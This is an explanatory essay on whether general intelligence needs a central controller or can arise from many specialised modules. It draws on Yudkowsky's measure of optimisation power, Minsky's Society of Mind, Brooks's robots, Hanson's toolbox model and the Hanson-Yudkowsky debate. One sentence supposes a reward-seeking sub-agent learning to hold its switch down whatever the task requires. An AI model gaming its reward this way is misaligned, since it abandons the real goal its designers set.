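# Can many small cognitive modules form a powerful optimiser without a controlling process?

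## What the question means

Theorists of mind and of artificial intelligence disagree about whether a mind that can solve almost any problem needs one general engine, or at least one process in charge of the rest. Some hold that many small parts, each doing a limited job on limited information, can be equally capable with nothing in charge. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether the brain contains an "executive", and AI researchers face the same choice when they decide between one large system and a group of smaller ones working together.

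People on both sides use "optimiser" and "control" loosely, and much of the disagreement disappears once they say which sense they mean.

### Optimisation and how to measure it

An optimisation process is anything that reliably brings about outcomes that rank high on some ordering and would be very unlikely by chance. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, gave the example of a Toyota Corolla. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange its atoms give a vehicle of any kind, and shuffling just the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always break it. The Corolla is far from the best possible car, but its designers still had to find one of the rare arrangements that work.

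This definition doesn't require a mind, so natural selection qualifies. When a reader objected that no car-maker works alone, Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he spoke of optimisation "processes" and not just "optimizers". He pointed out that a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as several crews of people. The term therefore doesn't specify whether the optimising system has a controlling process.

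Optimisation power puts a number on the achievement. The recipe in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) is to rank all the possible outcomes, count those at least as good as the one that came about, and compare that count with the total:

power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

A lock with 20 two-way switches has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible settings. If only one of them opens the lock, opening it is a one-in-1,048,576 result, or 20 bits of optimisation. Each further bit halves the share of possible outcomes that meet the target.

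The number of bits depends on the ordering. If all that matters is whether the lock opens, a setting with 19 switches right ranks no higher than any other setting that leaves it closed, and scores zero bits. If the ordering goes by the number of correct switches, 21 settings are at least as good as one with 19 right (the perfect one and the 20 with a single switch wrong), so 19 right scores about 15.6 bits. Ten right, the average from tossing coins, scores about 0.8 bits.

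The number of bits also depends on the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a comparison of several proposed formulas, assumes a default distribution, meaning beliefs about what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. Suppose the lock leaves the factory with 15 switches already right and the other five set at random. Those five will all be right one time in 32, so the same open lock now counts as 5 bits of optimisation.

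Yudkowsky admits that nobody can do this count for most real problems, and he offers the bits as an ideal for rougher measures to approximate. There is also no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, according to *Defining optimization*, which describes an open research problem in the theory of agents. One of its awkward cases is a bottle cap, which sharply narrows where the water can go.

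### Modules, sub-agents and general ability

A module is a part of a mind or machine that does one limited job with limited information. The fruit fly has good examples. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) mapped the wiring of an adult fly's brain and nerve cord, roughly 160,000 neurons, and used it to estimate how strongly each neuron influences the others. By this estimate, the neurons that drive muscles, glands and internal organs are influenced mainly by sensory neurons in the same part of the body, so a leg is controlled largely by signals from that leg.

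A sub-agent is a module with its own preferences or reward. A module that flips a switch whenever a lamp is dark is not a sub-agent, because it only follows a rule. If it were rewarded for saving electricity and could adjust its behaviour to earn more reward, it would be a sub-agent, and it might learn to hold its switch down regardless of what the lock requires.

General ability means reaching high-ranking outcomes, with reasonable use of resources, across many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. Yudkowsky calls intelligence "efficient cross-domain optimization", where a domain is a kind of problem, such as chess or bridge-building. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) treats intelligence as always relative to some domain of inputs and outputs, so a claim of general ability has to specify which domains it covers. These can't include every conceivable problem, because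 the "no free lunch" theorems show that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible optimisation problems. An algorithm that does better than average on some problems must do worse on others. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore restricts intelligence to the problems that arise in worlds with regularities, where better-than-average performance on unknown problems is possible, and this report uses "general" in that sense.

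### Three jobs of control

"A controlling optimisation process" may refer to any of three jobs.

The design process is whatever shaped the modules before they ran, whether natural selection, a training procedure or an engineer. A run-time controller is a part that decides which modules act, and on what, while the system runs. Credit assignment means working out which parts helped or harmed a joint outcome and adjusting them accordingly.

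A system can have some of these without the others. A music box has a designer, but no part of it chooses the next note, and nothing corrects the wrong note that a bent pin plays. Salespeople who work alone on commission have no one directing them from hour to hour, but each of them sees the results of their own work. A ship's captain who never hears whether the cargo arrived in good condition directs the crew without being corrected by that result. When one person says that a mind needs a controller and another cites evolution or a market as a counterexample, they may well be talking about different jobs.

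The jobs also depend on one another. *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex*, an article on control in the brain, describes a controller as something that selects which component will act without involving the components in the decision. According to the article, only a bias that was there from the start or error feedback from the consequences of the action can guide this selection. Feedback from an intermediate stage doesn't help, because only the final output can be right or wrong, unless outside information comes in earlier. If this is correct, a controller that selects well owes its skill to a design process or to feedback on results, and identifying the controller leaves most of that skill unexplained.

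Psychologists call a version of this difficulty the homunculus problem, after the "little man in the head". *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited* (2026) describes it as explaining an ability by an inner agent that already has the ability. According to *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change*, early models of cognition did roughly that. Around the turn of the century, many psychologists concluded that such theories might explain what is under control but not how the control works. With slogans such as "Let a hundred idiots flourish!", they sought to break the executive up into simple functions.

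Other theories still include an executive. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* describes a central executive with limited capacity and compares it to a national government that delegates routine business but takes a matter back when something unexpected happens, so control can come in degrees. In the fly, Bates and colleagues found that regions involved in learning and navigation supervise the local circuits, and they read the wiring as support for theories in which those regions are not essential for action. In *Neural dynamics of cognitive control*, Zhou, Ochsner and Bassett (2025) write that human cognitive control is still "incompletely understood" as a distributed process, despite long study.

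### The lock with twenty switches

In the lock example, we can give each switch its own module. Each module can only see a lamp and flip its switch.

Suppose first that each module has its own lamp, which lights when its switch is right. A module flips its switch if the lamp is dark, so it flips at most once. From a random start, about ten modules will flip their switches, which they can do simultaneously, and the lock opens. There is no controller, and no module has information about the other nineteen switches. Each module has hit a one-in-two target, which counts as one bit, and because the switches are independent, the bits add up to 20.

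Suppose a single lamp replaces the twenty and lights only when all 20 switches are right. A setting with 19 right then looks the same as one with none right, so the modules learn nothing from partial success and can only try settings one after another. If they never repeat a setting, they need about 524,000 attempts on average, half the total, which takes six days at one attempt a second. Modules that flip switches at random and keep no record of past attempts need about twice as long. Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) describes this kind of search through a large space as the fallback for problems that nobody knows exactly how to solve.

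The modules now fail because they lack information, which a controller would not supply. A controller that set all twenty switches would still have only the single lamp to go by, and it too would need about 524,000 attempts. The most it could do is prevent repeats, and good design can do that without a controller. If the modules are linked like the wheels of a mileage counter, so that each one flips when its neighbour completes a full cycle, the row will step through every setting exactly once.

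Coordination does help with a third lock, where one shared dial displays how many switches are right. Say eight modules flip at once and the reading drops from 11 to 9. Three of the flips must have helped and five must have hurt, but the dial doesn't show which, so this is a small example of the credit-assignment problem. If the modules take turns instead, each can keep its flip when the reading rises and undo it when the reading falls, and the lock opens after at most 20 trial flips plus the reversals. Something has to arrange the turns, such as a controller that calls on the modules one by one or a fixed rota that the designer built in.

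The simulation in Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) has the same arithmetic as the single-lamp lock. Each organism had 20 possible neural connections, and only one pattern of them improved its chances of reproducing. Evolution alone never solved the problem in their runs. When the genes could leave some connections for the organism to set by trial and error during its life, the population found the pattern after far fewer than 2²⁰ organisms. Hinton and Nowlan compare the effect to searching for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close. Learning reduced the number of organisms needed, but each organism ran many learning trials.

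All three locks end up open, and each counts as 20 bits of power, so power alone doesn't distinguish opening a lock in twenty flips from opening it in half a million attempts. A reader of *Optimization* complained that if time and evaluations aren't counted, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search. Yudkowsky's essay addresses this by dividing power by the resources used, which is why his definition of intelligence includes the word "efficient".

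Before we credit a system's power to its modules, we have to ask how many of the bits came from its designers. In the lock with twenty lamps, someone wired each lamp to light at the correct position, so the wiring already contains the answer and the modules only copy it. Yudkowsky notes a similar ambiguity in Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Its programmers did their work once, while the program had to work out every game afresh.

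### The compact and ensemble hypotheses

The essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, which presents itself as exploratory, gives names to two positions on general ability.

The compact general intelligence hypothesis is that one non-composite method can optimise efficiently across most real problems. The method need not work on problems that never come up in reality. The efficiency requirement excludes random search, which would eventually find every answer in a finite space. If the hypothesis is true, a system that gets better at prediction in one domain should reliably get better in many others.

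The ensemble general intelligence hypothesis is that efficient general ability is always a combination of many narrow optimisers. On this view, any other method is hopelessly inefficient or not general enough, if it exists at all. If the hypothesis is true, skill at prediction in one domain doesn't necessarily carry over to another, and a system mostly has to learn each new domain separately.

The ensemble hypothesis leaves open whether minds need a controller. The essay's version includes procedures that select narrow optimisers, coordinate them and combine their results, and it allows a system to generate new optimisers as problems arrive. When a commenter distinguished a mind that can build new specialists from one with a fixed stock, the essay's author replied that only the adaptable kind was a serious candidate for general intelligence. The process that builds and selects the specialists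 might be a run-time controller or something more diffuse.

Four views have serious defenders. The first is that intelligence is efficient optimisation, the ability to reliably hit small targets in large spaces of possibilities, and that great generality requires a general engine. The second is that many specialised parts, each good at its own kind of problem, are enough. The third is that something must settle which parts prevail, but competition among them can do this without a controller. The fourth is that no collection of parts can think generally unless something has access to everything in the mind.

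## The case that intelligence is efficient optimisation

The idea that thinking is a kind of search is about as old as the digital computer. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Alan Turing suggested that "intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search". Besides the search an individual carries out, he described an evolutionary search for combinations of genes that survive and a search for new techniques by the human community as a whole. He thought that people develop no intellectual power in isolation and have to spend their first twenty years or so absorbing what others have found.

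The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby preferred the word "selection". He pointed out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that solving nearly every problem in a puzzle book means picking one element from a set, so intellectual power may be the same as "power of appropriate selection". Ashby measured selection in bits, like information, and whoever selects has to get those bits from somewhere. The lock with a single lamp was so hard to open because each failed attempt supplied almost no information.

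### Legg and Hutter's formula

Half a century later, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π (pi) is the agent, a complete rule for choosing the next action from everything observed so far. An environment, μ (mu), takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum of the weighted rewards, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's intelligence.

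Suppose there were only two environments, one with a 3-bit program and one with a 10-bit program (real ones would be far longer). An agent that earns 0.8 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 0.8 ÷ 8 = 0.1. An agent that earns the full 1 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores 1 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.001. By this measure, the first agent is about a hundred times as intelligent. But program length depends on the computer, and the ranking could reverse on a computer where the second environment has the shorter program. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is unbiased only if we restrict the choice of computer.

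The formula depends only on actions and rewards. A collection of modules and a single unified system get the same score if they act alike, however much time or computing power each uses.

### Power and its price

Yudkowsky came to his version while trying to write a science-fiction story. He recalls in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he used to think of evolution and intelligence as opposites, one blind and the other able to look ahead. The story involved a physical effect that limited which events could happen, with no thought or evolution behind it, and he had to work out what the three had in common. He concluded that each narrows the future to a small part of what is possible.

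*Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* argues that minds and natural selection both hit very small targets in large spaces of possible plans or designs. The smaller the target, the greater the optimisation power, measured in bits.

Optimisation power can't be the whole of intelligence, though. A commenter called Toby gave a good example under another of Yudkowsky's essays, *Economic Definition of Intelligence*. The task is to write ten million binary digits in which every digit matches its neighbours. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so a program that writes either one exerts 9,999,999 bits of optimisation, yet a beginner could write that program in a few lines. Writing ten million digits that play as a nice song scores fewer bits, because many more strings qualify, but it seems much harder.

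Yudkowsky replied that the first task only seems easy because we think of the short program without noticing any effort. Someone who could only submit random strings to a pass/fail tester would find it harder than the second. Another commenter objected that a tester with graded marks would make it easy again. Both are right, and the lock with one lamp differs from the lock with a dial in the same way. Bits measure how small the target is, but the difficulty of hitting it depends on what the searcher knows and what feedback it gets.

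This is why Yudkowsky divides power by the resources used. In *Optimization*, he also suggests the alternative of counting how much optimisation had to go into the system beforehand.

Finding a name in a telephone directory of 1,048,576 names takes about 524,000 looks on average if the names are in random order, because we have to check them one by one. If they are in alphabetical order, twenty yes-or-no questions are enough, starting with "Is it in the first half?" Both searches find one name in about a million, so both have a power of 20 bits. But each question contributes one bit, while each look in the one-by-one search contributes about 0.00004 bits.

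Someone first had to sort the names, which takes around 20 million comparisons for a million names. This isn't worth doing for a single look-up, but after about forty look-ups, sorting has saved as many comparisons as it took.

If intelligence is judged relative to the resources used, evolution can be both powerful and, in Yudkowsky's word, stupid. It produced the butterfly, which engineers still can't build. But he writes that evolution needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. He estimates that evolution has had 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments, and thinks human engineers would do overwhelmingly better with the same resources.

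Nobody can check that. Human engineers also use brains that natural selection took billions of years to produce, so if prior optimisation counts towards the resources they use, evolution's must be included. The directory suggests an answer, which is that evolution had to produce the brain only once, and people have used it on a great many problems since.

Yudkowsky counts natural selection as a powerful optimiser, and it has no run-time controller. On his account, therefore, a powerful optimiser doesn't need such a controller, but it remains open whether an efficient optimiser does.

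Yudkowsky admitted that "divide by resources" is handwaving. Suppose one mind gets 40 bits of optimisation out of a trillion calculations and another gets 80 bits out of two trillion. The ratio is the same, but the second mind has hit a target about a trillion times smaller, and he suspected that it has the better design. The economist Robin Hanson, who sees intelligence as a large stock of specialised tools, wanted to treat a mind more like a factory and ask how its output changes with each input. Yudkowsky answered that somebody has to put a value on the inputs and outputs, and that market prices are only as good as the judgement of the people who set them. He concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs can't be ranked.

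### The argument from new achievements

None of this shows that general intelligence needs a general core. Yudkowsky wants a definition of intelligence to separate function from form, so his definition doesn't determine what is inside a mind. The further argument needed for a general core comes from what humans have done recently.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the current version of this argument in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that a peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can go miles below the surface, and that humans have outdone both with aircraft and submarines they designed. Natural selection never tested our ancestors on flight or deep diving, and their hardest engineering problem was something like a spear. We must therefore have inherited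 an ability to learn about things our ancestors never met, rather than an instinct for aircraft or submarines.

For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares judge generality by how much a system can learn, and give little weight to how much it already knows. They compare two people who have just moved to a town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her three routes, but Beth can get anywhere and can also work out how to avoid rush-hour traffic. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that some kinds of learning are like having the map.

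Their example from AI is the contrast between Deep Blue, which could play only chess, and AlphaGo, the first program to beat the best human players at Go. A variant of AlphaGo's algorithm went on to break records in chess, and the same algorithm did very well at Atari video games. This is good evidence that some methods are much more general than others, but the generality was in the training procedure, which belongs to the design process. The developers trained a separate network for each game, so each finished player was still a specialist.

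The human case has a similar gap. It rules out a mind with a fixed set of specialists, one for each problem its ancestors faced, but not a collection that builds new specialists or puts old ones to new uses. Someone who designs a submarine might be combining separate abilities for shapes, quantities, tools and language.

No single brain produced the submarine either. A commenter on *Optimization* reckoned that with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard he might build a motor vehicle, but that on a desert island he would manage a wooden bicycle at best. Yudkowsky agrees that human inventions build up over time because people pass on skills through language and writing. He also thinks that we take the brain's share for granted, since telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would not work. That is a fair reply to anyone who credits everything to culture. It shows that human brains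 have something chimpanzee brains lack, but this could be one new mechanism, several new parts or better connections between old ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in *If Anyone Builds It* that they don't know how generality works, and they say that no mature formal theory exists.

### What the view concedes to collections

Yudkowsky once argued strongly against looking for a single principle. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he called intelligence "a supersystem composed of many mutually interdependent subsystems" and compared the subsystems to organs. The heart's function is to supply the rest of the body with oxygen, not to run down prey, and a human without one dies rather than becoming less efficient. He blamed many of AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple process would explain everything about the mind.

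This is very different from the compact hypothesis, but it doesn't fit the ensemble hypothesis neatly either. Yudkowsky's system may lose all its skills if one part is removed, where a collection of narrow optimisers would lose only one, because the system's parts specialise in internal jobs that the other parts rely on.

The 2002 paper lists neural networks among the standalone tools that are no substitute for such a system, but most of AI's progress since then has come from neural networks. Yet a trained network may well contain many specialised parts of its own, so the paper could be right that an intelligent system has many such parts, even if it was wrong about how to build one.

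By 2008 Yudkowsky's term "optimisation process" was broad enough to cover the economy and the history of science behind a nuclear power plant. In the 2025 supplement *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, he and Soares go further. They divide the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering towards what one wants, and they count anything that does this work as intelligent. Their example of a predictor is the stock market, which predicts short-term share prices across a huge range of companies far better than any individual can. It does so because anyone who spots a mistake can get rich by correcting it. An individual can sometimes beat the market on a single company, as Warren Buffett did when he made twelve billion dollars in six years by being right about Bank of America.

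No controller tells traders in a market what to think, so defenders of efficient optimisation already accept that a crowd with nobody in charge can outperform its members, at least at prediction in a narrow domain. Their example of a system that steers outcomes, Stockfish, is a single chess program rather than a crowd.

The same page has a result about scoring predictions that helps explain when a group of predictors will do well. The standard method scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The total score is then the same whether we treat the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two, so we can add up the scores of separate modules, like the bits in the lock with twenty lamps.

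However, the module with the second question has to know the answer to the first. Suppose the sky is grey on half of all days, and the ground is wet on exactly those days. A forecaster who knows the pattern is uncertain by one bit a day. Two modules that can't communicate, one for the sky and one for the ground, are uncertain by one bit each, so together they have one more bit of uncertainty a day than the forecaster. In a market, traders do some of this communicating through prices, which they can all see.

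### Whether anything could count as an optimiser

Hanson raised a more basic worry in the comments on *Optimization*. If we can attribute any preferences we like, we can explain any behaviour as the optimisation of something. A rock in a field would then be a perfect optimiser for lying there. Hanson found it interesting that this doesn't seem to cause much trouble in practice.

Yudkowsky argues that calling something an optimiser must shorten our description of what it does. Suppose thirty coin flips produce a jumbled sequence of heads and tails. Listing the results takes 30 bits. We could claim that a mind wanted exactly this sequence, but specifying what it wanted would also take 30 bits, so the description would be no shorter. In contrast, "Deep Blue tries to win at chess" is a short description that lets us predict how game after game will end, even though we can't predict the moves.

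*Measuring Optimization Power* adds the condition that no simpler description works as well. If a coin always lands heads, we can say just that, and adding that it wants to land heads explains nothing more. Describing a system as having goals is useful when, after disturbing it, we can't predict its next steps but can still predict where it will end up.

A commenter on that essay warned against inferring an optimiser from an unlikely result alone. If every optimiser we know of exerts at least 100 bits of optimisation, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries.

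The reply deals with the rock, but it means that whether something is an optimiser depends partly on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict humans from the workings of their brains without mentioning our goals. By the same test, a committee or a market counts as a single optimiser if an observer can predict its behaviour more briefly by assigning one goal to the whole than by describing its members.

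### Whether abilities lie on one scale

A second objection is that the definition, even if mostly right, doesn't yield a ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. But there are a great many goals and environments, and no neutral way to sort them into types and decide how much each type should count. If one model scores a system's intelligence at 3.56, another model about as plausible will give a very different score.

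They also think humans look general partly because we choose the tests. We don't count it against our intelligence that we can't detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads. They doubt that a single underlying capacity lets a person both see objects in a cluttered room and solve verbal puzzles. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, and warn against drawing conclusions about general intelligence from either.

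In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that intelligence doesn't lie on a single scale. They reply that animal intelligence doesn't either, yet humans are far ahead of chimpanzees. This argument works for very large gaps, because a mind that is better at nearly everything will rank first under most ways of weighting different abilities.

It doesn't resolve the complaint about who wrote the list. Legg and Hutter's formula was a serious attempt to avoid that problem, since it includes every computable environment and weights each one by program length. Hibbard's result shows that someone still has to choose the computer that runs the programs.

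The reply also gives little support to a general core, because a mind with one excellent core and a mind with a larger and better collection of parts would both be ahead on many tasks at once. To tell them apart, we would have to see whether improving one skill also improves untrained skills, since the compact and ensemble hypotheses differ on this.

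## The case that intelligence is a large collection of specialised parts

The best-known version of this view grew out of a robot that stacked children's blocks. In the late 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert at MIT's AI laboratory, with their students, connected a mechanical hand and a camera to a computer and tried to make it copy block structures. According to *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003), the work took several years and hundreds of small programs, and no single method worked well alone. The robot could rarely make out a block's shape from the camera image alone, so it also needed knowledge about which objects were likely to be there. Minsky concluded that only a society of different processes could be enough, and his 1986 book *The Society of Mind* extends this idea to the whole mind.

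### Minsky's society

Minsky uses the word "agent" for a component simple enough to understand. An agent is about the size of a subroutine, and most of Minsky's agents are modules rather than sub-agents. An "agency" is a group of agents that does something none of its members can do alone. In the book's running example, an agency called Builder makes towers by switching on Begin, Add and End. Add relies on Find, Get and Put, and Get relies on Grasp and Move. From outside, Builder seems to know how to make a tower, but none of the agents in it knows how.

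Simple agents have trouble communicating. Each has its own way of representing things, and the fewer things an agent does, the less likely it is that another agent does anything corresponding to them. Minsky's main solution is the K-line, an agent whose only function is to switch on a particular set of other agents. He gives the example of a mechanic who repairs a bicycle with red paint on his hands. Every tool he uses ends up with a red mark, so next time he can start by picking up the red ones. A K-line similarly records which agents were active when a problem was solved and reactivates them when a similar problem turns up, so no agent has to understand another's representations.

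Under Minsky's principle of non-compromise, quoted in Nygren's *Glossary of Terms*, the longer a conflict persists among an agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes among its own competitors. If the conflict goes on too long, other agents take over. Suppose a child's Play agency includes Builder and Wrecker, which knocks towers down. If the two keep competing for a turn, Play weakens, and Eat or Sleep may take control of the child.

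Other parts do supervise. A "B-brain" has no connection to the outside world and monitors only another part of the same brain. It can detect that this part is going round in circles without understanding the problem. Minsky also thought that children's minds grow partly by adding managers. His example in *Papert's Principle* (1988) is judging which of two amounts is greater. A new administrator called Appearance reports "more" when the agent Tall is active and "less" when Thin is active. If someone pours water from a wide glass into a tall, thin one, both are active, so Appearance reports nothing. Another agency can then decide, such as one that remembers that nobody added any water.

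Minsky's society therefore has plenty of run-time control, divided among many small managers with narrow responsibilities rather than held by a single controller. In an early paper he compared it to a human administrative organisation. People sometimes wrongly cite it as an example of a mind without direction.

Minsky's theory is also largely untested. Singh, who supported it, found few attempts to implement much of it. By contrast, Soar, a rival architecture built on a small set of basic mechanisms, went through a series of working versions. The systems most similar to Minsky's design were "blackboard" systems, in which specialist programs read and write on a shared board. Their builders struggled to control what happened on the board, and nobody had built one with even hundreds of specialists. Singh thought such systems might need more managerial knowledge.

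### Brooks's layered robots

Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, tried to do without most of the managers. In the design he published in 1986, a robot's lowest layer keeps it from hitting things, a second makes it wander, and a third makes it head for distant places that look reachable. Each layer connects sensors to motors through a handful of very simple machines, and no layer contains a full model of the world. A higher layer can override a lower one by replacing its inputs or blocking its outputs. When the higher layer is inactive, the lower one keeps working, so a robot whose third layer breaks down still wanders without hitting things.

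Brooks's six-legged robot Genghis walked over rough ground using 57 simple finite-state machines and no central program for walking. This demonstrates that coordinated behaviour doesn't require a central controller. But Brooks had decided in advance which layers of machines could override others, so his design supplied much of the control.

The programme did well at walking, avoiding obstacles and, later, vacuuming floors, tasks in which the robot can sense most of what it needs at the moment it acts. It did much worse at tasks that required memory or planning. In a 1991 essay, Brooks himself asked how many layers one could add before their interactions became too complex, and whether networks with fixed wiring could learn. The same year two other roboticists, Hartley and Pipitone, complained that they couldn't design the layers independently, because the upper layers interfere with the internal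 workings of the lower ones. Many robot builders eventually kept the reactive layers but added a planner above them.

### Why selection might favour specialists

Minsky and Brooks argued mainly from their experience of building things. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argued that natural selection could hardly have produced anything but a mind made up of many specialised parts.

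Part of their argument is that an animal has too many possible sequences of actions to try them all. If it chooses among ten actions at each of six steps, it has a million possible sequences, and most of them are useless or fatal. A general method that assumes nothing about the problem has no basis for skipping any of them, but a specialised method does, because facts about the problem are built into it.

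The other part is about feedback. What counts as success differs between choosing food and choosing a mate, and the only standard common to all such problems is how many descendants an animal eventually leaves. An animal can't use that standard to guide its daily life. For example, it can't learn by trial and error that mating with a sibling tends to produce unhealthy offspring, because the evidence arrives years later and has many other possible explanations. The modules in the lock with a single lamp face the same problem. Selection operates over thousands of generations, which is long enough for the pattern to have an effect, so it can produce an aversion to mating with anyone the animal grew up with.

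I think the feedback argument is the better of the two, but it shows only that a learner needs guidance from somewhere, which is less than Tooby and Cosmides wanted to show. Natural selection could supply that guidance through specialised rewards and aversions, such as hunger, disgust and fear. A fairly general learner could then work out how to satisfy them.

Selection may also divide its solutions less neatly than the argument suggests. *Facilitated Variation* reports simulations in which logic circuits evolved towards a fixed goal that can be split into three smaller operations. The successful circuits were non-modular and didn't split that way. They are tiny compared with a brain, but the result shows that an evolved solution need not have the same parts as the problem it solves.

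### Hanson's toolbox

Robin Hanson also starts from evolution, but he asks how an evolved brain could be general. His model is the metabolism of single-celled organisms. A bacterium can live in many environments because it makes many more enzymes than it needs in any one of them. This uses extra resources, but when the food supply changes, the bacterium often already has the enzymes it needs. Skeletons adapt more slowly because animals don't carry spare bones that could be swapped into new roles.

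Hanson suggests that the human brain is more like the metabolism. On this view, the brain has an extra-large toolbox of mental modules that can be connected in many ways, along with some simple, general methods of searching for useful combinations. Each module may be finely made, but the set as a whole has little structure. It is also highly redundant, so the brain can do most tasks in many different ways.

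The search for combinations of modules happens on three timescales. Evolution tries them out over many generations. A single brain starts life densely connected, then prunes its connections as it finds paths that work. Hanson thinks this would explain why a practised task activates less of the brain and why people often recover abilities after brain damage. The third search happens through culture, as people copy practices from one another, and a practice partly specifies which modules to use when.

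On this account, our modules are much like those of other primates, but at some point our ancestors had enough good ones to copy each other's behaviour reliably, and the cultural search could begin. The human advantage over other primates therefore needn't come from a new mechanism for thinking.

Hanson's model has a search process but no controlling process. He describes the search as simple and attributes nearly all of the system's ability to its tools. If the search turned out to be the difficult part, his view would be much closer to Yudkowsky's.

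### Sixteen gates and four

Hanson's argument for redundancy relies on an example from electronics. Trial and error that accepts only improvements gets stuck when every small change makes things worse, even if a much better design exists further away. In *How Does Evolution Escape Local Maxima?*, Hanson takes a solution from the biologist Andreas Wagner. If many different designs do the same job equally well, evolution can drift from one to another without performing any worse, and it may reach a design that is one small change away from something better.

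The example is a circuit with four input lines, four output lines and some logic gates between them. Hanson reports that innovation is easy with 16 gates but not with four. The original study, *The evolvability of programmable hardware* (Raman and Wagner, 2010), simulated such circuits on a computer.

Raman and Wagner allowed five kinds of logic gate, each of which turns two on/off signals into one. A circuit's function can be written as a table with four output bits for each of the 16 possible inputs. The table has 64 bits, so there are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible functions. There are about 10⁴⁵ circuits with 16 gates, or roughly 10²⁶ per function on average, though some functions have far more than others.

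Raman and Wagner took circuits computing 1,000 different functions and altered them at random, one step at a time, by changing the type of a gate or moving a wire. They kept only alterations that left the function unchanged. Typically, more than half of all possible single alterations preserved the function. After 2,000 steps, almost 80% of these random walks had reached a circuit that differed from the original in all 52 places where two circuits can differ.

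This drifting makes new functions available. After six steps, over two-thirds of the functions available through one more alteration had not been available that way at the start. The shortest route the researchers found between circuits for two rare functions was typically about ten alterations.

Four-gate circuits have very little of this slack. There are only 467 million of them, and together they compute about 4 million functions, or around 115 circuits per function. Hanson writes in passing that four gates can produce every mapping from four inputs to four outputs, but this is wrong. By Raman and Wagner's count, they can produce about one in 4.5 trillion. With so few circuits per function, they also have little room to drift. Raman and Wagner call circuits of minimal size "utterly unevolvable".

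The random walks show that new functions are close by, but nobody in the study was selecting for a useful one, which limits what it tells us about minds. A more serious problem for Hanson is that logic gates are about as generic as parts can be. The circuits are flexible because they have many spare gates and many ways to wire them, and a large, uniform neural network has plenty of spare parts too. The study is good evidence for redundancy, but it doesn't favour a collection of specialised parts over a large number of identical ones.

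Hanson worries that spare gates use resources. If circuits could shrink and selection favoured smaller ones, evolution might remove everything the current job doesn't need and then get stuck. Wagner answers that organisms face many environments. The bacterium *E. coli* can live on more than 80 different sources of carbon, and in any one environment it could lose any of over 70% of its chemical reactions without growing more slowly. Hanson isn't sure this solves the problem. He suggests that whatever sets the amount of spare complexity must change much more slowly than the rest of the genome, so that lineages keep their spare parts long enough to benefit.

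### The dispute with Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a shared blog in 2008, and again in person in 2011, about whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. The answer depended partly on whether general ability comes from a few deep insights into how to build a mind, which one team might find, or from thousands of good modules, which no team could improve all at once.

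Hanson's favourite precedent was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson points out that the team had remarkable foresight and tools for improving its own tools, yet lost most of its funding within a few years. He concludes that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

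Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) lists the reasons Yudkowsky gave for expecting big insights into a mind's architecture. One was that humans have completely dominated chimpanzees. Hanson attributed this to culture, which brings only small benefits until a species has enough support for it and very large ones after that. Another was that the invention of science brought progress in many unrelated fields. Hanson argued that science needed enough people communicating with one another, but no change to the brain. Yudkowsky also argued that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and Hanson replied that this could come from overall brain chemistry or from tasks that draw on each other's abilities.

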